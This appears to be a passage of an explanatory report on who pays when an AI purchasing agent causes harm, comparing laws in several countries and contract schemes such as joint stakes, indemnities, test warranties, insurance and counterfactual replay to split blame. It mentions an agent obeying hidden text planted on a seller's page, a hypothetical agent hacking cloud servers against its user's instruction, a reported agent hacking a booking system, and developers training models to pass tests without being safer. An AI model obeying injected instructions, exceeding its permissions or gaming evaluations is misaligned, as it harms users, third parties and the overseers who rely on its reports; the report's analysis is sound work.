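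These rules determine which firm regulators can hold to account and fine, but they do not entitle a deployer to recover a forfeiture from its developer. They could help an injured person, because under the product liability directive a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the person suffered.

### Negligence and autonomy in the United States

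California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If a supplier sued Pellow and the developer over the leaked quotes, neither could make that argument. Both could still contest causation and foreseeability, and each could blame the other. The developer would point to the old quotes that Pellow left where the agent could access them, and Pellow would point to the model's training.

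AB 316 does not create a new right to compensation, so the supplier still has to prove its case under existing law. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without fault, at least if they see AI as socially useful. A plaintiff would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. This is harder while standards of reasonable care are still forming, though published comparisons such as Gray Swan's might help set them.

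Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, argues that a plaintiff need not always explain what went wrong inside the system. If an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. The same reasoning might show that something was wrong with Pellow's agent, but not whether the model or Pellow's permissions were to blame. Lior thinks the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Both Calo and Lior are offering legal commentary rather than describing court rulings.

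California's highest court has decided two cases that would make Pellow's own negligence claim difficult, though neither involved AI. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses lost customers after a gas leak drove residents out of a neighbourhood. The court refused the businesses compensation in negligence because they had suffered no injury or property damage. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), it rejected a borrower's negligence claim for purely financial loss because the claim arose from his contract with the bank. Pellow would face both objections. The supplier whose quotes were leaked has no contract with the developer, but it would still face the first objection because it has lost only money.

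But the same court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a company cannot use a contract to limit damages for injuries it causes wilfully. A liability cap would therefore not protect a developer that deliberately harmed its customers, but Pellow's developer did not intend any harm.

### Where jurors put the blame

An injured person who sues in the United States may need to persuade a jury. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans recruited online acted as mock jurors. Each judged two of four short cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company supplying the AI system, the person using it and the system. After being told that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, they divided the fault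 again.

At first, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. Three of them gave identical first answers about the leaked manuscript but later reassigned the system's 15% share differently.

| | Victim | Supplier of the AI | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
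| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the harm were $100,000 and each party paid only for its own share of the fault, the supplier would owe $55,000 under A's answer and $30,000 under C's. The victim would recover $90,000 under A's answer and $75,000 under C's.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), some of the AI's share moved to the victim, the user or both instead of going entirely to the supplier. That figure includes people like B, who scaled up everyone's share in proportion. When the researchers allowed for this, blame still moved towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame away from the supplier.

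The participants read brief descriptions and decided alone, while real jurors hear evidence and deliberate together. The study also did not separate a model's developer from the company that deploys it. Nguyen and colleagues think how those two split responsibility is mainly a matter for their contracts. A jury might still see the developer as the supplier and a business like Pellow as the user, and could then put some of the blame for the model on Pellow.

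A 2026 Colorado law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It does so only for discrimination claims in which a covered automated system materially influenced an important decision about a person, so it would not apply to Pellow's flour purchases.

### Singapore and actions that nobody foresaw

Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), asked more than 20 people from the country's legal community how the law should treat harm from AI agents. The group included academics, private lawyers and staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) is a commentary that summarises their discussions and makes no policy recommendations.

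The group's main example is an agent that has to book a popular class for a user named Alice. It cannot open the document with her details because a cloud company's service is down. Alice has told it to ask before taking any serious step, but she is asleep, so it hacks into the cloud company's servers. The hack exposes other people's data, which thieves then use. Axios reports a similar allegation from Australia, that a man's agent hacked a booking system to get him into a full fitness class.

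In negligence, the defendant generally has to foresee only the type of harm, not how it happens, so it does not necessarily help a company behind such an agent to say that nobody could have foreseen the hack. A firm that runs a trading agent may never imagine the agent stealing from other accounts, but it can imagine the agent losing people money. The leak of Pellow's quotes is similar, since commercial loss to suppliers is a foreseeable result of a careless purchasing agent, even if the hidden text is a surprise. Some members of the group went further and argued that everyone now knows agents act unpredictably, so companies that build or use them accept that risk, but this argument could make a company liable for almost anything.

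The group did not settle who should pay when every company has taken reasonable care and an agent still causes harm. One option was to make a defined set of companies liable without fault. The victim could claim from any of them, and the companies would divide the cost according to how much control each had. Supporters thought this would spare victims from tracing a fault through several companies. Critics feared that liability would be open-ended and that users would be less careful. A possible compromise would limit such liability to high-risk uses or to sales to consumers, and the second limit would exclude a business like Pellow.

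Singapore's courts are more open than California's to negligence claims for purely financial loss, because they have applied the same basic test to every kind of damage since a 2007 ruling. Pellow's contract would still weaken its claim, since a court considers the agreement between the parties when deciding whether one owed the other a duty of care. But Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act lets courts reject some unreasonable exclusions of liability in standard business terms.

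The Singapore ruling in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) deals directly with automated trades. A technical failure at a cryptocurrency exchange led to trades at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. The court held that the trades were binding. It considered what the other side's programmer knew when writing the program, and found no knowledge of any mistake. One judge dissented, reasoning that any reasonable trader would have recognised the price as an error. The programs followed fixed rules, so it is uncertain how the ruling applies to agents built on language models. If a court did apply it to Pellow, an agent that ordered 40 sacks of flour instead of 4 could bind Pellow to the purchase, and Pellow could forfeit its stake by refusing to pay.

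### The company behind a self-driving car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a car to drive itself only if an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or the software developer, has taken responsibility in advance for how it drives. That company must be reputable, financially sound and able to do the job. Regulators can fine it or order it to correct a fault. The person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but must take over when the car properly signals them to. In 2025 the government planned to have the scheme fully working in the second half of 2027.

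Under an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays the injured person first and can then claim from anyone else liable for the accident, which may include the manufacturer. The victim does not have to work out whether the software, a sensor or the owner was at fault. The insurer may refuse to cover an owner who altered the software or failed to install a critical safety update, so the owner still has a reason to take care.

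This approach gives the main duty to a company that can change how the car behaves, whereas the marketplace charges Pellow, which cannot retrain its model. But unlike the developer of a hosted model, a carmaker also knows what its product is for and controls most of its parts. The British rule would therefore suit the agent Pellow built less well than OpenAI's dots, where one company supplies the whole agent.

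## Ways to make the developer share a forfeiture

Courts and standard contracts would leave Pellow with nearly all of its $50,000 loss, but Pellow, its developer and the marketplace could agree beforehand to split it differently. They would want the developer to bear between a quarter and half of each forfeiture, so that the developer makes the training fix and Pellow keeps its approvals. They could do this in several ways.

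| Arrangement | What triggers a payment by the developer | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Joint stake | Any forfeiture | The marketplace's adjudicator |
| Indemnity for defined model failures | A forfeiture that follows a failure on an agreed list | A verifier who checks the logs |
| Warranty on test results | A test score worse than the developer promised | An independent tester |
| Insurance with recourse | A loss that the policy covers, then a claim against the developer | The insurer, then an arbitrator or court |

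### A stake posted by both companies

Suppose the developer posts $15,000 of the stake and Pellow posts $35,000. Each loses its part whenever the agent breaks the rules, so *s* is 0.3, which is within the range that motivates both companies. Nobody has to work out whose fault the failure was.

Some research prototypes come close to this. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) lets either the agent's operator or a surety, a company that guarantees someone else's obligation, post the money. A model developer could act as the surety. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), the company that develops and runs the agent posts all the money. Neither system requires the company that trained the model to contribute.

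Sharing every forfeiture also creates an opportunity for fraud. A supplier friendly with Pellow could plant hidden text and let Pellow's agent obey it. The supplier would collect $50,000, Pellow would lose $35,000, and the two could divide $15,000 of the developer's money. The marketplace could prevent this by paying victims only part of the forfeiture. If victims receive a fraction *v*, the fraud is profitable only when

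*v* > 1 − *s*.

At *s* = 0.3, it stops paying once victims receive less than 70% of the forfeiture, but honest victims then go partly uncompensated.

A developer might prefer to post something other than cash. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) mentions computing time and inference credits, which are prepaid use of a model, as possible collateral. If $15,000 of credits cost the developer only $5,000 to supply, its real share would be 10%, too little to justify the fix. A flour mill may also have no use for the credits.

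### What locked money costs

At 5% a year, locking up $50,000 costs Pellow $2,500 a year. If the developer posts 30% of the stake, it bears $750 of that cost and the total stays the same. For 1,000 such customers, the developer would lock up $15 million, at a cost of $750,000 a year.

A common reserve could be much smaller. With both precautions in place, the developer would expect about 40 forfeitures a year and pay $600,000 for them. If the failures were independent, a reserve of $1 million would nearly always last the year. But one faulty model version could make hundreds of agents fail in the same week and exhaust the reserve. In Hua and colleagues' system, later claimants would then have to wait until someone adds money.

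Locked money can also affect the quality of an honest agent's work. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that earns a fee on the business it handles and attracts more business as its reputation grows. It can also cheat once, lose its stake and start again with a poor reputation. A stake proportional to the business reduces the gain from cheating, but it costs the agent money even when it behaves honestly. For example, with a fee of 6%, a stake of 30% and a 5% cost of locked money, the agent keeps

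6% − (30% × 5%) = 4.5% of the business it handles.

Better work attracts more business, but each extra dollar of business now earns a quarter less. In the model, a larger stake never leads an honest agent to put more effort into quality and can lead it to put in less. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that still deters cheating. They also suggest paying interest on stakes, or accepting stakes in assets that have few other uses.

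The effect should be weaker in Pellow's case, because its stake stays at $50,000 however many orders it places. The developer would have to lock up another $15,000 for each new customer, but doing so would cost only $750, about 3% of that customer's $24,000 fee.

### An indemnity for defined model failures

Under an indemnity, the developer pays only when the model fails in a way the contract defines. One definition might be "the model used a tool because it followed instructions in text returned by another tool". This would cover the dishonest seller's trick but not a leak caused by Pellow's own instructions.

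Hua and colleagues show how software could check such a promise. The agent's provider registers a rule, such as "the assistant emails only addresses on this list", together with a payout and a reserve. The harness records every tool call, and after each one the user receives a signed fingerprint that would reveal any later change to the record. A user who suspects a breach files a challenge and posts a bond. The provider then has three days to send the record to a verifier, who runs the rule on it. The user wins if the provider sends nothing or sends a record that does not match the fingerprint.

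On three sets of test tasks, the system caught 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained a violation. The rate rose to 79.8% when the researchers changed some agents to record information such as the user's consent in a fixed format. The system raised false alarms in about 7% of runs without a violation. It caught 93% of successful prompt injections, but this figure is inflated because the researchers wrote some rules to match known attacks, down to the exact phishing link. For customer-service rules, it caught 18% of the runs with violations before the change in record-keeping and 60% afterwards.

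Missed failures reduce the developer's real share. If the contract promises 30% but the verifier confirms only 79.8% of the covered failures, then

*s* = 0.30 × 0.798 = 23.9%,

which is just too low for the developer to make the fix. The contract would have to promise about 32%.

A breach of the rule shows what the agent did, but not whether the model or the deployer caused it. To decide whether the developer owes an indemnity, the verifier would also need the system prompt and the text the model had read. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow automatic payment when the service that holds the affected data has signed the evidence, and send evidence signed only by the operator's own software to arbitration. Under their scheme, Pellow's log would go to arbitration. Pellow and the developer could avoid some disputes if both signed a fingerprint of each request and response as it passed between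 them.

Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude data leaks, public disclosure and irreversible transfers because nobody can limit the loss in advance. The marketplace instead fixes the forfeiture at $50,000, whatever harm the leak does, so a developer could cover a known part of that sum.

An indemnity gives the developer a reason to train against the listed failures, and perhaps to neglect the others. Pellow would keep its approvals as long as it bore at least half of the loss. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard indemnities cover intellectual property claims, so a customer would have to negotiate this one.

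### A warranty based on test results

A developer could also promise a test result. For example, it might promise that its model will obey no more than 5% of the hidden instructions in a purchasing test, and agree to pay each customer $1,500 a year if an independent tester finds a higher rate. With 1,000 customers, failing the test would cost the developer $1.5 million, so it would rather spend $1 million on the fix if that is enough to pass.

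This arrangement has a big advantage over sharing forfeitures because it makes the developer pay for poor training without reducing Pellow's reason to be careful. The payment does not depend on whether Pellow loses its stake, so Pellow still bears the whole $50,000 loss and keeps the full $4,000 that approvals save.

The contract has to specify how many attempts the test includes. If the model's true rate is 4%, a test of 500 attempts will show a rate above 5% about one time in ten by chance. With 5,000 attempts, this would almost never happen. A model with a true rate of 8% would pass the smaller test less than 1% of the time, so the smaller test mainly puts the honest developer at risk.

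The bigger danger is that the developer trains its model to pass the test without making it safer elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found that this can happen. The tester would have to keep the test private, replace it often and make it resemble wholesale purchasing, and somebody would have to pay for that work.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers such a warranty in its standard terms. Armilla AI, Munich Re's AiSure and AXA XL sell related insurance against risks such as a model performing worse than expected, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But the insurer pays, so a claim costs the developer money only if the developer bought the insurance itself and its premium rises as a result.

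### Insurance that claims against the developer

An insurer that pays for a loss usually takes over the customer's right to claim against whoever caused it. Lawyers call this subrogation. If Pellow insured its stake, the insurer could pay Pellow and then claim against the developer.

An insurer with 200 such claims could pay for one expert report and use it in all of them, so it would be more likely than Pellow to pursue a claim. But it would be bound by the limits in Pellow's contract, and even on the generous assumptions used earlier, the developer's expected share would be only 7.2%.

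A performance bond would work better. Builders buy these bonds from a surety, which pays the customer if the builder fails to finish and then recovers the money from the builder. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists such bonds among the precedents for its proposed standard for AI agents. Under that standard, an underwriter charges a premium, may demand collateral from the agent's provider, and reimburses the user after a covered failure. The software has been published, but the scheme has been tested only in simulation. If a model developer bought a bond for 30% of each customer's stake, the bond's terms would require it to repay the surety, and the cap in its contract with Pellow would not limit that repayment.

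Insurance can make the deployer careless. If a policy covered the whole stake, Pellow would save nothing by paying for approvals. With a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer bears, Pellow would keep them if

0.08 × deductible > $2,000, so deductible > $25,000.

The insurer could instead require approvals as a condition of cover.

An insurer might influence the developer more through premiums than through claims. If it covered 1,000 bakeries, it would quickly see which models lost the most stakes. With a $25,000 deductible, the training fix would save the insurer 0.08 × $25,000 = $2,000 a year per customer, and it could offer businesses that used the improved model a discount of up to that amount. The discount would give buyers a visible reason to pay the developer for the fix, which costs $1,000 per customer.

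Pellow may have trouble finding such a policy. The Claims Journal article, a Reuters report from August 2026, describes the views of eight executives and several analysts. Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies, mostly to clarify how existing wording applied to AI rather than to add exclusions. But some executives said parts of the industry were discussing exclusions for losses that a single model causes at many companies at once. They were also discussing costly decisions by an agent that works as designed, which some insurers may not count as cyber events.

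Other kinds of policy seem to be tightening faster. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability and professional errors policies, and that most customers have not checked for them. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they are writing it in. Her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has an interest in drawing attention to the gap.

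Pellow might persuade a cyber insurer that the dishonest seller's hidden text was an attack. But a wrong order for oven parts involves no attacker, and liability policies often exclude penalties a customer agreed to by contract. Insurers also have little data to price these risks. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that deploy AI barely appear.

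### Dividing the fault by running the task again

The marketplace might want each company's payment to reflect how much it contributed to a particular failure. It could estimate this by rerunning the failed task with one thing changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that restores a recorded moment in an agent's work, edits the text or swaps the model, and lets the agent continue from there many times.

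Suppose Pellow's agent has leaked the quotes, and an expert reruns the task in four ways.

| | Original model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 12% of runs fail | 3% |
| Better prompt | 9% | 2% |

The two changes together remove 10 percentage points. If the expert changes the prompt first, it removes 3 points and the model then removes 7. If the expert changes the model first, it removes 9 points and the prompt only 1. Neither order is more correct, so the expert averages them:

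prompt: (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 points
model: (7 + 9) / 2 = 8 points.

The developer would bear 8/10 of the forfeiture, or $40,000, and Pellow $10,000. This average is the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley. The shares always add up to the total. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows, for its own version of the method, that a party's share never falls when its influence on the outcome grows.

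The result depends heavily on what the expert compares.

| Comparison | Model's part of the reduction | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Average of both orders | 8 of 10 points | $40,000 |
| Prompt changed first | 7 of 10 | $35,000 |
| Model changed first | 9 of 10 | $45,000 |
| Pellow also bears the 2 points that neither change removes | 8 of 12 | $33,333 |
| A less improved model (8% alone, 6% with the better prompt) | 3.5 of 6 | $29,167 |
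| Old quotes out of reach instead of a better prompt (1% alone, 0.5% with the better model) | 4.75 of 11.5 | $20,652 |

For the same leak, the developer's bill ranges from about $21,000 to $45,000, depending on the comparison used. Each side would argue for the comparison that suits it, so they should choose one before anything goes wrong. A fair comparison might use the best model the developer was selling on the day of the failure and a written standard for setting up a purchasing agent. Using a later model would make the developer pay for not having invented it sooner.

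Leaving out a possible cause also distorts the answer. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) simulated payment problems in which messages between financial systems arrived late or never. In one example, an agent closes a case because it never receives confirmation of a payment, and the customer pays for goods that never arrive. A method that could change only the agent's actions attributed every such loss to the agent, $114,383 in all. In 27.8% of these cases, testing one message at a time did not give the right total, often because either of two faults was enough to cause the loss. Sharma's agents were simple rule-based programs, so language models would add uncertainty. For Pellow, the comparison should also cover the harness and the marketplace's own messages.

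The result also varies by chance, with a margin of error on the developer's $40,000 of about $6,000 either way for 1,000 runs of each combination and about $19,000 for 100 runs. Assuming each run costs $1, the larger test costs $4,000, which is reasonable for a dispute over $50,000 but not for one over $500.

A panel of people could decide smaller cases more cheaply, though not necessarily more consistently. Nguyen and colleagues asked mock jurors whether each party had any legally relevant fault before asking them to assign percentages. Even so, the three participants who ended up disagreeing about the leaked manuscript would have charged the supplier between $15,000 and $27,500 of a $50,000 forfeiture.

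### Records and old model versions

To repeat a task, the expert needs everything the model read at the time:

- the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the full history of messages;
- every tool result, including a copy of the seller's catalogue page, which the seller may since have changed;
- the versions of the harness and the model, with their settings;
- the agent's permissions, and any approvals by Pellow's staff.

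The expert also needs simulated tools, as in all of Shah's demonstrations, so that the reruns do not send real messages or place real orders. Shah tested the method's accuracy on artificial cases with known answers. In one, the failure happened only if two steps both went wrong, and the method gave them almost equal blame, 0.44 and 0.45.

Only the developer can keep old versions of a hosted model. If it retires a version 60 days after giving notice and the dispute takes six months, nobody can repeat the task on that version. The contract should require the developer to keep each version, and let the expert use it, for as long as customers can make claims. Storing the weights is cheap, although the developer would also have to keep the software that runs them. If the developer deleted the version, it could pay a share set in the contract for that case. A similar rule should apply to Pellow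 if it loses its logs.

Keeping the right version does not guarantee the same output. Shah notes that hosted models can respond differently to identical input even with the usual randomness switched off. The expert can measure how often the agent fails, but may never reproduce the original leak word for word.

### A split that changes with the setup

An 80% share might fairly describe one leak, but it would be a bad permanent rule. If the developer always paid 80%, Pellow would drop its approvals, because they would cost it $2,000 a year and save it only $800.

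The solution is to recalculate the split from the precautions in place when the agent failed. In the running example, the yearly risk is 4% with both precautions in place, and each missing precaution adds 8 percentage points. Suppose each company is responsible for the 8 points that its own missing precaution adds, and the developer takes 30% of the remaining 4 points and Pellow 70%. If Pellow has dropped its approvals but the developer has made the fix, the risk is 12%. Pellow is responsible for 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 10.8 of those 12 points, so it pays 90% of the forfeiture.

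| Precautions in place | Yearly chance of forfeiture | Developer pays | Pellow pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4% | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| Approvals only | 12% | $38,333 | $11,667 |
| Training fix only | 12% | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| Neither | 20% | $23,000 | $27,000 |

Including the cost of approvals, Pellow now expects to spend $3,400 a year if it keeps them and $5,400 if it drops them, whatever the developer does. The developer expects to spend $1,600 per customer if it makes the fix and $4,600 if it does not. Each company bears the full cost of its own neglect, but together they never pay more than $50,000. This avoids Holmstrom's obstacle because payment depends on precautions that an expert can check.

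In practice, an expert could rerun the software more easily than reconstruct the approvals, because a log does not show whether the manager read each request. Estimating the effect of each precaution for every forfeiture would also be expensive. A simpler contract could require the developer to pay 30% if the log shows that approvals were in use, and nothing if it does not. In the running example, both companies would still take their precautions under this contract.

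### What developers could object

A developer might say that it cannot see what each customer does with the model, so it cannot set a price for the risk. This is a serious problem for a promise that covers every customer automatically. It is less serious if customers apply for cover and declare their stakes, tools and permissions, as they would to an insurer. The cover also has a fixed maximum. With both precautions in place, a 30% share would cost the developer

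$600 in forfeitures + $1,000 for the fix + $750 for locked money = $2,350 per customer each year.

If the developer raised Pellow's price by that amount, Pellow would still be $3,000 a year better off than it is now, because it would lose its stake less often, pay less when it did and have less money locked up. But the 4% risk behind this price is invented, and a real developer would have to start with a cautious estimate and a low limit.

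Careless customers are another worry. A customer without approvals would cost the developer $1,800 a year in forfeitures instead of $600, and the riskiest customers would be the most eager to buy cover. The developer could pay only when the customer has kept to an agreed setup. *Resourced Authority* (2026) uses a similar condition for deployers, capping their liability at their bond only while the agent stays within approved limits. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose that online platforms should have to admit agents that meet certified safety requirements but could refuse the rest. A marketplace could similarly accept joint stakes only for certified setups. Requiring every business with such a setup to buy cover would also prevent the riskiest businesses from being the only buyers.

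Developers might also withdraw from risky uses. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, warn that strict liability would discourage businesses from using agents if they could not manage or insure the risk. In Pellow's case, ordinary forfeitures of $600,000 a year are only 2.5% of the $24 million that the developer earns from these customers, but a faulty update that made all 1,000 agents fail would cost it $15 million. The developer could reasonably ask for a limit on its total payments for any one version, but a low limit would weaken its reason to prevent the worst failures.

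Some withdrawal would be useful, because an agent that does more harm than good should not be in use. But a developer that pays for the harm and gets none of the benefit may also refuse uses that are worth the risk, so it should be able to refuse the cover and still sell the model. Pellow could then post the whole $50,000 itself, as it does now. A business using an open-weight model would often have to do the same, since a developer that gives its model away receives no fee from which to pay a share.
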